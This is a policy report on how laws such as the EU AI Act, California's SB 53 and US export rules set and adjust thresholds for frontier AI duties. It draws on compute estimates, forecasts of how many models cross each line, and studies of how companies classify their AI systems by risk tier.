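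Arnold and Bernardo reply that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that governments set speed limits even though nothing changes between 65 and 66 miles per hour. But a driver at 66 risks a small fine at most, so the comparison works for a duty to publish a few facts about a model and is less convincing for a year of testing. A better reply comes from economics, where Rasmusen (1995) shows in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* that the best penalty does not always rise smoothly with the harm. Some AI duties can't rise smoothly either, since a company either appoints an independent auditor or doesn't.

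Lawmakers can still make the jump smaller by imposing duties in steps, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did with its three tiers. If the first step in the $5 million example cost $1 million, developers would gain by stopping short of the line only if they had planned to exceed it by less than about 14%. With a $50,000 registration duty, that figure falls to 3%. Toner and Fist favoured starting with a registry, in which developers would report compute, model design, test results and safety practices to the government. Each extra tier adds another line to dispute, though each line matters less.

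A rebuttable presumption helps a developer whose model falls on the wrong side of the line by mistake. It does little for one that wants certainty before spending $100 million, especially in the EU, where the duties continue while the Commission considers the rebuttal. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions that could be granted later and more easily. A developer might be released from some duties if months of use showed that its model hadn't contributed to a particular risk, or if people had stopped using the model. Lawmakers would have to choose whether such exemptions were automatic, and whether the developer, an outside certifier or the regulator decided.

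Official designation can reach developers below the line, which reduces the benefit of stopping there. If a developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP thought it had an even chance of being designated anyway, stopping would save it only $2.5 million on average, and the break-even point would fall from 1.33 × 10^26 to about 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP. This works only if developers believe the threat, and the Commission has yet to carry it out publicly. A designated company can also challenge the decision in court.

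Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, also criticizes scholars for arguing about how to classify conduct without saying what should follow from the classification, which makes it hard to tell whether they really disagree. This criticism applies to much writing on frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending is an example, because they don't specify the duties it would trigger. The threshold might be too high for a duty to register and too low for a duty to host government inspectors on site.

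### Choosing what to measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises lawmakers to start with a measure that matches the purpose of the law. An exemption meant to protect start-ups should depend on the size of the business, and a duty meant to prevent misuse should depend on what the model can do. But the measures closest to harm tend to become available last. The table applies the working group's practical tests to five kinds of trigger.

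| Trigger | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through whoever runs the chips | Ignores how people use the model; ages as algorithms improve |
| Training cost | Before training, as an estimate | Only with access to accounts | Hard to compare between developers; falls with chip prices |
| Capability | After training | Yes, if they can repeat the tests | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
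| Use or reach | After release | Partly; even the developer of an open model may not know | Too late for duties on training |
| Company size or spending | From budgets and past accounts | Mostly, if the company publishes accounts | Can miss small laboratories and catch large firms in other industries |

What a law can require depends on when developers learn that it covers them. A legislature can't expect a developer to follow rules on training data if the developer finds out only after release. Verification also matters, because developers often decide for themselves whether they have duties. The working group cites earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a law may have little effect if only the regulated organisation can decide whether it is covered. SB 53 has that weakness, since a developer doesn't have to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

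The working group concludes that no single measure is enough and that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. It sees compute as a first filter at most, as do Heim and Koessler, and Arnold and Bernardo.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should mostly stop basing its coverage on models. One of their main examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the combination. Arnold and Bernardo accept that longer reasoning improves results but think training compute still matters, because the model with more of it tends to do better when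 both have equal time to reason.

Some dangers come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of its models, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only together, if one is a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, once a drug has left the factory, its maker's conduct rarely makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

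Focusing on the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running.

These are good reasons to put duties on companies, but they don't settle what should trigger those duties. SB 53 uses a model to identify the company and then requires the company to write a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a hybrid a possible intermediate step, though it keeps the problems of counting compute. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include both of them, also separates the two questions. It defines frontier AI by performance but calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and governance.

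They favor a company trigger because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators who aren't AI specialists can follow the changes. A spending threshold also does well in the cost-jump model. Under the same assumptions, $5 million in duties at a $1 billion line would tempt only developers planning to spend between $1 billion and about $1.1 billion to stay under the line. But relabeling spending, or moving a payment from December to January, is easier than shrinking a training run.

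A developer might also split its research among several companies so that none reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking law does with its tests of common control, and that so few firms are near the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious. A law aimed at the largest developers would also miss most of the danger if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good solution to this under-inclusion, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The same objection applies to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a regulator could lower that threshold to reach smaller models, whereas no plausible spending threshold would reach everyone with a copy of such a model.

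### Who may move the line

EU treaties let legislators delegate the power to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. The AI Act lets the Commission amend specified compute thresholds, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and add benchmarks and indicators. The Commission couldn't use this power to create a new duty for models with systemic risk.

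An American federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, take and answer comments, issue a final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as BIS did when it waived the waiting period for a chip rule in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute.

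The agency may then have to defend its new line in court. An energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not say exactly how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 under *Chevron* deference, which *Loper Bright* later ended. Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that set its own compute figure under a law mentioning only "frontier models" would be in a similar position.

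Congress can avoid this by expressly telling the agency to define the term, but a very broad instruction creates a different risk. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets BIS set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little compute. If BIS then adds a capability test, a sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly approved such a large expansion. Permission only to adjust the compute figure would be safer in court but would not help BIS regulate the new kind of AI.

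The older nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its legislative power, is less of an obstacle. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. It upheld a federal telephone subsidy programme under the same test in 2025.

An agency may need to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers caught up. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

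### A reserve of power

If a statute already covers nearly all AI, an agency that can loosen the trigger can impose duties on companies that the legislature chose to leave alone. Arnold and Bernardo describe the fear that an agency might increase the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. Even if the agency never uses this power, a start-up that sees a 5% chance each year of facing new duties that would cost it $5 million has an expected cost of $250,000 a year. Schuett's objection to over-inclusion is therefore somewhat stronger when an agency can loosen the trigger.

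How much reserve a wide definition creates depends on who can use it. California's definition creates very little, because only the legislature can change the trigger. The European Commission has more, especially over the compute threshold. BIS has the most, and used it for AI training in 2025 and cloud computing in 2026 without a new statute. The worry about expansion is strongest for the law that regulators can update fastest as technology changes, because they would use the same power to expand it.

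Legislators can limit the power without removing it. Besides a clause stating the law's purpose, Arnold and Bernardo propose fixed review dates and a duty to consider particular evidence. They would also allow an exemption for open-source models that a regulator could lift only by showing that these models materially increased a specific risk, that lighter restrictions would not be enough, and that the new restriction was narrow. The regulator would have to gather this evidence before restricting an open model, and people might already have downloaded the weights by then.

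## Model counts and forecasts: how technical change moves models across a fixed line

How often a regulator needs to move a compute threshold depends on how fast models change. Developers spend more on training every year, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Algorithms also improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year, and models that have it can end up below the threshold. In 2024, when the AI Act became law, researchers were still arguing about whether training compute was worth measuring.

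### The argument over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler based their case for compute as a first filter largely on scaling laws, the measured tendency of models to make fewer prediction errors when developers train them with more compute. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so the models' failures do more harm.

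Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already occurred in models far below either figure, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, contrasts compute with birth weight, where a threshold works because low weight is clearly and directly related to harm.

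Hooker's main evidence was that small models increasingly outperform large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B with about 1/22 as many parameters. That comparison exaggerates the problem for a compute threshold, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Falcon took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about five times the 7 × 10^23 or so used for Llama-3 8B. The example still supports Hooker, because the model trained with less compute performed better.

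Heim and Koessler replied in a revised version of their paper that Hooker had misjudged the limited role they gave thresholds, which was to serve as a filter that only starts an investigation.

Later evidence has helped both sides. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning and similar later stages usually added about 1% more compute. That advice soon became outdated. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on later training that improved the model's reasoning. They now accept that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened. But they also note that developers have mostly used efficiency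 gains to do bigger training runs instead of cutting their spending. This continued spending suggests that more compute still makes models more capable.

### Estimating a model's training compute

In the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, the 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

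Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below the American threshold of 10^26. The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant words to each other, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included it in a fuller calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula was only about 6% too low.

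DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of compute, and only the active parameters go into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the model's training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, five months after Meta released that model and with less than a tenth of its compute.

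The leading models of 2026 are harder to place relative to the line. *Our latest work*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, shows Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the institute's capability index in November. Neither company appears to have published its model's parameter count, training tokens or total compute. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is still that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

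Hardware gives a rough idea of how large a training run was possible in 2026. The online forecast *Slowdown After 2028* projected that OpenAI's data centre site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that year, with a combined peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second. Running at 40% of that peak for 105 days, they would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations. This is an estimate of capacity and doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model with that much compute.

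| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | One-third | One-thirtieth |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 times | Two-fifths |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times | 5 times |
| Largest run a 2026 site might support | 4 × 10^27 | 400 times | 40 times |

### How many models are above each threshold

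Around mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew. Twelve of the 33 estimates were within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold, though some of those had better support.

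Estimates of a model's training compute can depend on fine judgements, as with Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch estimated would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch listed the model at 10^25 because it outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. The developer would know the true figure, so the uncertainty mostly affects outsiders. But it weakens the argument that they can check whether a company has crossed the threshold.

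The 33 models came from 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models. A rising count of models therefore overstates how many companies take on new duties, since a company that already has a safety framework and an evaluation team can reuse them for its next model.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold up to 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They assumed the largest run each year would take 5% to 50% of the training compute, and divided the rest among models of different sizes.

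That division is based on data from 2017 to 2023, when developers as a group used about ten times as much compute to train models of one size as models a tenth of that size. About 90% of all training compute therefore went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Kumar and Manning filled each size band with randomly chosen models until the band's compute ran out, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

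| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The totals are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted their forecasting model to data from those years. Their figure for the end of 2024 is a slightly better test. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

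A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starts from the largest training run each year instead of the total supply of compute. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The projection ranges from 10 if investment stalls to 80 if it booms, and by 2030 the range is 61 to 528. Both forecasts use Epoch's database, so they are not fully independent. Erben and colleagues extrapolated the count above 10^25 with two curves, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. All three forecasts show growth, but none is precise enough for an agency to plan its staffing more than a year or two ahead.

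These totals also do not translate directly into numbers of models with legal duties. Some of the models are available only in China, and it is unclear whether a video generator counts as general-purpose under the AI Act. On the other hand, Epoch counts a base model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry. A company that modifies somebody else's model heavily enough could also have duties that no forecast includes. The database leaves out many smaller models too. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guide to which models are general-purpose, but only 156 of them were notable enough for the dataset behind its forecast.

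A count of models above a threshold also doesn't measure risk. In the worked example at the start of this report, the count would be 100, but only 40 of those systems are dangerous. GPT-4 stays in the cumulative total however far newer models surpass it. If most of the 165 models forecast for 2028 are as outdated as GPT-4, the growth is mainly over-inclusion. If each is more dangerous than GPT-4 was, the threshold is selecting the right models and the regulator needs more staff. Distinguishing these cases would require tests of the models or records of the harm they do.

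### Bigger budgets and better algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, since training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which includes the cost of serving customers, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

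Cheaper chips account for most of the rest. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could train with ten times as much compute after about six years. A fixed threshold therefore covers the richest developers first, and eventually some that never tried to catch up with them.

Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers could reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17.

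In 2024 Heim and Koessler described models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as being at the frontier, and models between 10^26 and 10^27 as above it. A fivefold yearly increase from Grok 4 would put the largest run of late 2026 at around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about what the Abilene site might support. On that estimate, the largest run now uses 40 times as much compute as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. When legislators chose the American threshold, it covered almost no existing models. It now covers models well behind the leaders, although the number has not changed.

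Better algorithms work in the other direction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates of their effect. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the figure at around threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold. These estimates are close but don't measure quite the same thing; Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, worked from falling prices.

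Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 8 × 10^23 by December 2026, or 4 × 10^23 with Amodei's figure. A model trained with either amount would still be above the EU's guide figure of 10^23 and would be subject to the lighter duties, but not those for systemic risk. In California it would be subject to no duties under SB 53.

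To correct for both trends, a regulator would have to raise the threshold as frontier compute grows and lower it as algorithms improve. The table starts from 10^25 and assumes fivefold growth in frontier compute and threefold progress in algorithms.

| Years later | Threshold that keeps its distance from the largest models | Threshold that keeps covering the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
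| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200. The choice between them depends on the law's purpose. If regulators want early warning of abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should follow the frontier. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act requires this, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models without specifying a date. If regulators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that ability is just as dangerous when a cheaper model has it.

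The second threshold may not need to fall as fast as the table implies. Defenders can also use AI, and society may learn to cope with a capability that was alarming when new, but it may have little time to adapt. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched what the best closed models could do six or seven months earlier.

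### What training compute leaves out

Reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best models have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index. Models that don't reason this way have improved by 6 points a year. Some of that difference comes from additional training, which counts toward a training-compute threshold. The rest depends on how much computing the user or operator pays for, so the same model can be more capable for one customer than for another. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in the revoked American executive order includes compute used after training.

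Distillation also weakens the measure, because a small model's total leaves out the compute spent on its larger teacher. Erben and colleagues considered adding that compute but concluded that there is no reliable way to decide how much to add. Adding all of it would treat a modest model like its teacher, but leaving it out ignores what the model learned from that teacher.

In decentralised training, computers at several sites train one model together. The total compute is still the sum of the operations at every site, but it is harder for outsiders to check because each cloud provider has records only of its own part. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU and the United States have both relied on figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to submit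 two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a much larger gap would be a reason to ask questions. Even an honest developer within 40% of the threshold could have one estimate above it and one below.

### Ways to move the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold captures too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Of Epoch's 33 models, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, so in mid-2025 the change would have excluded nearly all the others. The Commission could still designate any that worried it.

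That solution would not last long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. The reviews would have to keep raising the threshold, and EU procedure is slow for that. Compute roughly doubles in the six months between reviews, and the Parliament and Council can take up to six months to decide whether to object to a change, so one amendment might take effect as the Commission was starting on the next.

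A relative threshold would avoid repeated amendments. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new one trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The forecast is stable partly because their method assumes that compute will stay divided among large and small models much as it was before. Past counts varied more, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but they don't show the rapid growth seen in the number of models above a fixed threshold.

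A relative threshold makes it harder for developers to plan. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a developer then announced a model trained with 4 × 10^27, the threshold would jump to 4 × 10^26 the next quarter. The developer of a new model trained with 10^26 would then have no duties for it, although the developer of an identical model released a month earlier did. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies would time their disclosures to influence the threshold. Because a relative threshold rises with the frontier, it also worsens the problem of capable small models.

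Hooker would instead set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and would rank models by an index that combines compute with several other measures. The threshold would depend heavily on which models the regulator counted. The top 5% of 300 models is 15 models. If developers released another 300 small ones, the top 5% would be 30, and the threshold would drop even though nothing had changed at the frontier. An index could reflect what a model can do, but developers would know a model's scores on most of the measures only after training it.

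Regulators could also adjust compute for progress in algorithms, a measure called effective compute. With threefold yearly progress, a run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would count as about 1.3 × 10^26 by August 2024 standards. This would keep the threshold tied to a fixed capability, but the conversion is too uncertain to put in a statute. The estimates above imply an adjustment of 11-fold to 25-fold over those 28 months, and Erben and colleagues say that measuring algorithmic progress at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive.

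At a more basic level, a relative threshold requires the regulator to know how large the largest model is. The Commission can learn this from the notifications that developers must send it before they finish training. SB 53 gives California no such source, and the leading companies no longer publish their training compute.

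## Classification studies: how many systems carry duties, and whether people can tell

Most of the AI Act's duties for systems depend on use rather than training compute, which a developer can compare with a published number. A company therefore has to read a legal description and decide whether its product fits. Several research groups have tried this on hundreds of real products, and their results give a rough idea of how large the high-risk tier is and how often careful readers can't decide.

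### Estimates under the draft Act

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected "only 5% to 15%" of AI applications to be high-risk, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups. Two research groups tested the draft Act in 2023, and both found higher shares.

For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems from ordinary company departments. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found that one might be prohibited. It could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

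Some departments had many more unclear systems than others. Thirteen of the 14 marketing and sales systems were clearly low-risk and nine of the ten in human resources were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. For example, companies must by law watch for money laundering, and the draft did not make clear whether software that helps them do so works "on behalf of" the police. The researchers expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk tier, although their discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk.

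In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) started with 760 entries from an online directory in which organisations describe their own German AI projects. They discarded 225, mostly because the entry was too vague or did not describe a product. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then classified the rest separately and compared their answers. They failed to agree on 21 projects. Of the remaining 514, they put 31% in the high-risk tier, 8% in the transparency tier and 61% in the low-risk tier.

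That high-risk share is twice the top of the Commission's range, but medical devices made up 98 of the 160 high-risk projects. Without those 98, the share falls to 15%. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many medical companies are in the sample.

Before discussing their answers, all three raters agreed on 60.5% of the 514 projects. Random answers in the same proportions would have matched 26% of the time, so the raters' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. For 27% of the projects, at least one rater was unsure. Most disagreements ended quickly once the lawyer had explained the law or the computer scientists had explained the technology. But the raters did not agree more often or feel unsure less often after classifying hundreds of projects.

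The classification of eight of the 21 unresolved projects depended on the meaning of "safety component". One was a hearing aid with AI noise reduction, where the raters could not separate a safety function from the device's main function. Three were predictive maintenance systems, which forecast when a machine will need repair. Such software is probably not a safety component if ordinary inspections would catch whatever it missed. But a company that comes to trust the software may stop the inspections.

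### The 628 German startups

The appliedAI Institute, a non-profit, describes its 2026 study as the largest attempt to classify AI systems since the Act entered into force. An OpenAI search tool collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 startups. Five language models then classified each use with a prompt in which the institute's lawyers and AI experts had set out the Act's criteria. Each use received the most common classification, with ties going to the lower tier. Two people then reviewed every result and discussed any that either of them doubted.

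| Highest tier among a startup's uses | Startups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | Left out |

None of the startups had a prohibited use. The high-risk ones were concentrated in health care, transport and human resources.

The institute's results are compatible with the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk, although the institute concludes that the estimate does not apply to German AI startups. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use. A startup with three harmless products and one that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk in this study. The startups had 3.9 uses each on average, so the high-risk share of all uses could range from about 6.5%,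 if every high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, to about 25%, if all of their uses were high-risk. The institute's method is still the better way to estimate how many companies must prepare for the high-risk duties, because a company with even one high-risk product must do so.

The 25.4% figure is probably too high, because the reviewers had no official guidance on the exemption in Article 6(3) and so did not apply it. The figure also leaves out the 69 unclassifiable startups. With them included, the high-risk share of all 628 startups would be 23% if none of the 69 were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

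Some of those 69 startups could probably classify themselves, since they know more about their products than their websites show. One sells motion-tracking software, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it can also identify people. For others, the classification depends on how customers use the product. A battery-monitoring platform might be high-risk if a customer uses it for safety, for example in critical infrastructure. Small design changes can also affect the classification. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it also considers the characteristics of individual employees.

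The language models were not a reliable substitute for the reviewers. They rated 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of those to a lower tier, including 49 to low-risk. If the startups had relied on the models alone, 18% of the low-risk ones would have prepared for duties they didn't have. The reviewers found no high-risk startup that the models had missed, but they saw the models' answers before deciding, which may have hidden some errors. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Newer models would probably reason better about the law, but they still couldn't supply facts missing from a website.

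Among the 111 startups that build generative AI, 59% had transparency duties and 13% were high-risk. Only 28% faced no requirements, although the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face none. Transparency duties are light, and they reach more companies as generative AI spreads, even without an amendment to the Act.

### What happens when employees classify their own systems

Most companies will not have a panel of lawyers and computer scientists. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. They built a web tool that turns the Act's criteria into a series of questions, with definitions, examples, links to the legal text and an expert's contact details. Eleven employees each used it to classify a real project while at least two researchers watched. The other 67 then used it alone.

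The eleven often struggled to decide whether their software was an AI system at all, though the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the definition. The term "safety component" also caused trouble, partly because EU machinery law defines it differently, so an employee who knew the machinery rules could make a mistake without noticing. When answering the questions on prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was meant to do.

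The hardest question was whether any of 20 EU product laws covered the system and required an assessment by an outside body. An employee might need to know the scope and procedures of several of those laws to answer it. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine mentioned this one.

Only half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. Confidence is also a weak measure of success, because the researchers did not score the answers against a key, though they saw several misclassifications. Nine of the eleven observed employees had a background in engineering, computing or mathematics, so a small company without such staff would probably find the task harder.

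### What larger surveys add

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) surveyed 4,686 companies in November 2025. In DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), about 60% named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using data, more than named any other obstacle. DIHK did not ask the companies whether they knew their tier under the AI Act. Much of the uncertainty probably concerns privacy law, since *Digitalisation 2026* (2026), DIHK's English summary, calls data protection a core issue in all industries.

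The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) reports that 93% of companies affected by the AI Act expect fairly high or very high effort in implementing it. That figure excludes companies the Act does not affect, the ones a narrow trigger should spare. Neither survey measures how much time companies spend finding out that they have no duties.

### The American government's own AI

The United States has a much fuller count for its federal agencies, because most of them must list their uses of AI every year. A 2020 executive order introduced this duty, and Congress later wrote it into law. Under an April 2025 memo by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), heavier duties apply only to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must, among other things,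 test the AI before deployment and assess its impact, or stop using it.

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact, or 12.3%, compared with 16.5% in the equivalent category for 2024.

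Part of the fall comes from a change in NASA's reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, largely because it added research projects. Only one NASA use is high-impact, and without NASA the 2025 share would be about 14%. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies omit many uses of commercial software from the individual list unless they were high-impact, so the high-impact share of all civilian uses is lower than 12.3%.

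The trigger also became narrower. The Biden administration's version covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched 207 uses that had carried the older label and found that 32 lost it in 2025. In more than half of those cases, the agency gave the reason that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

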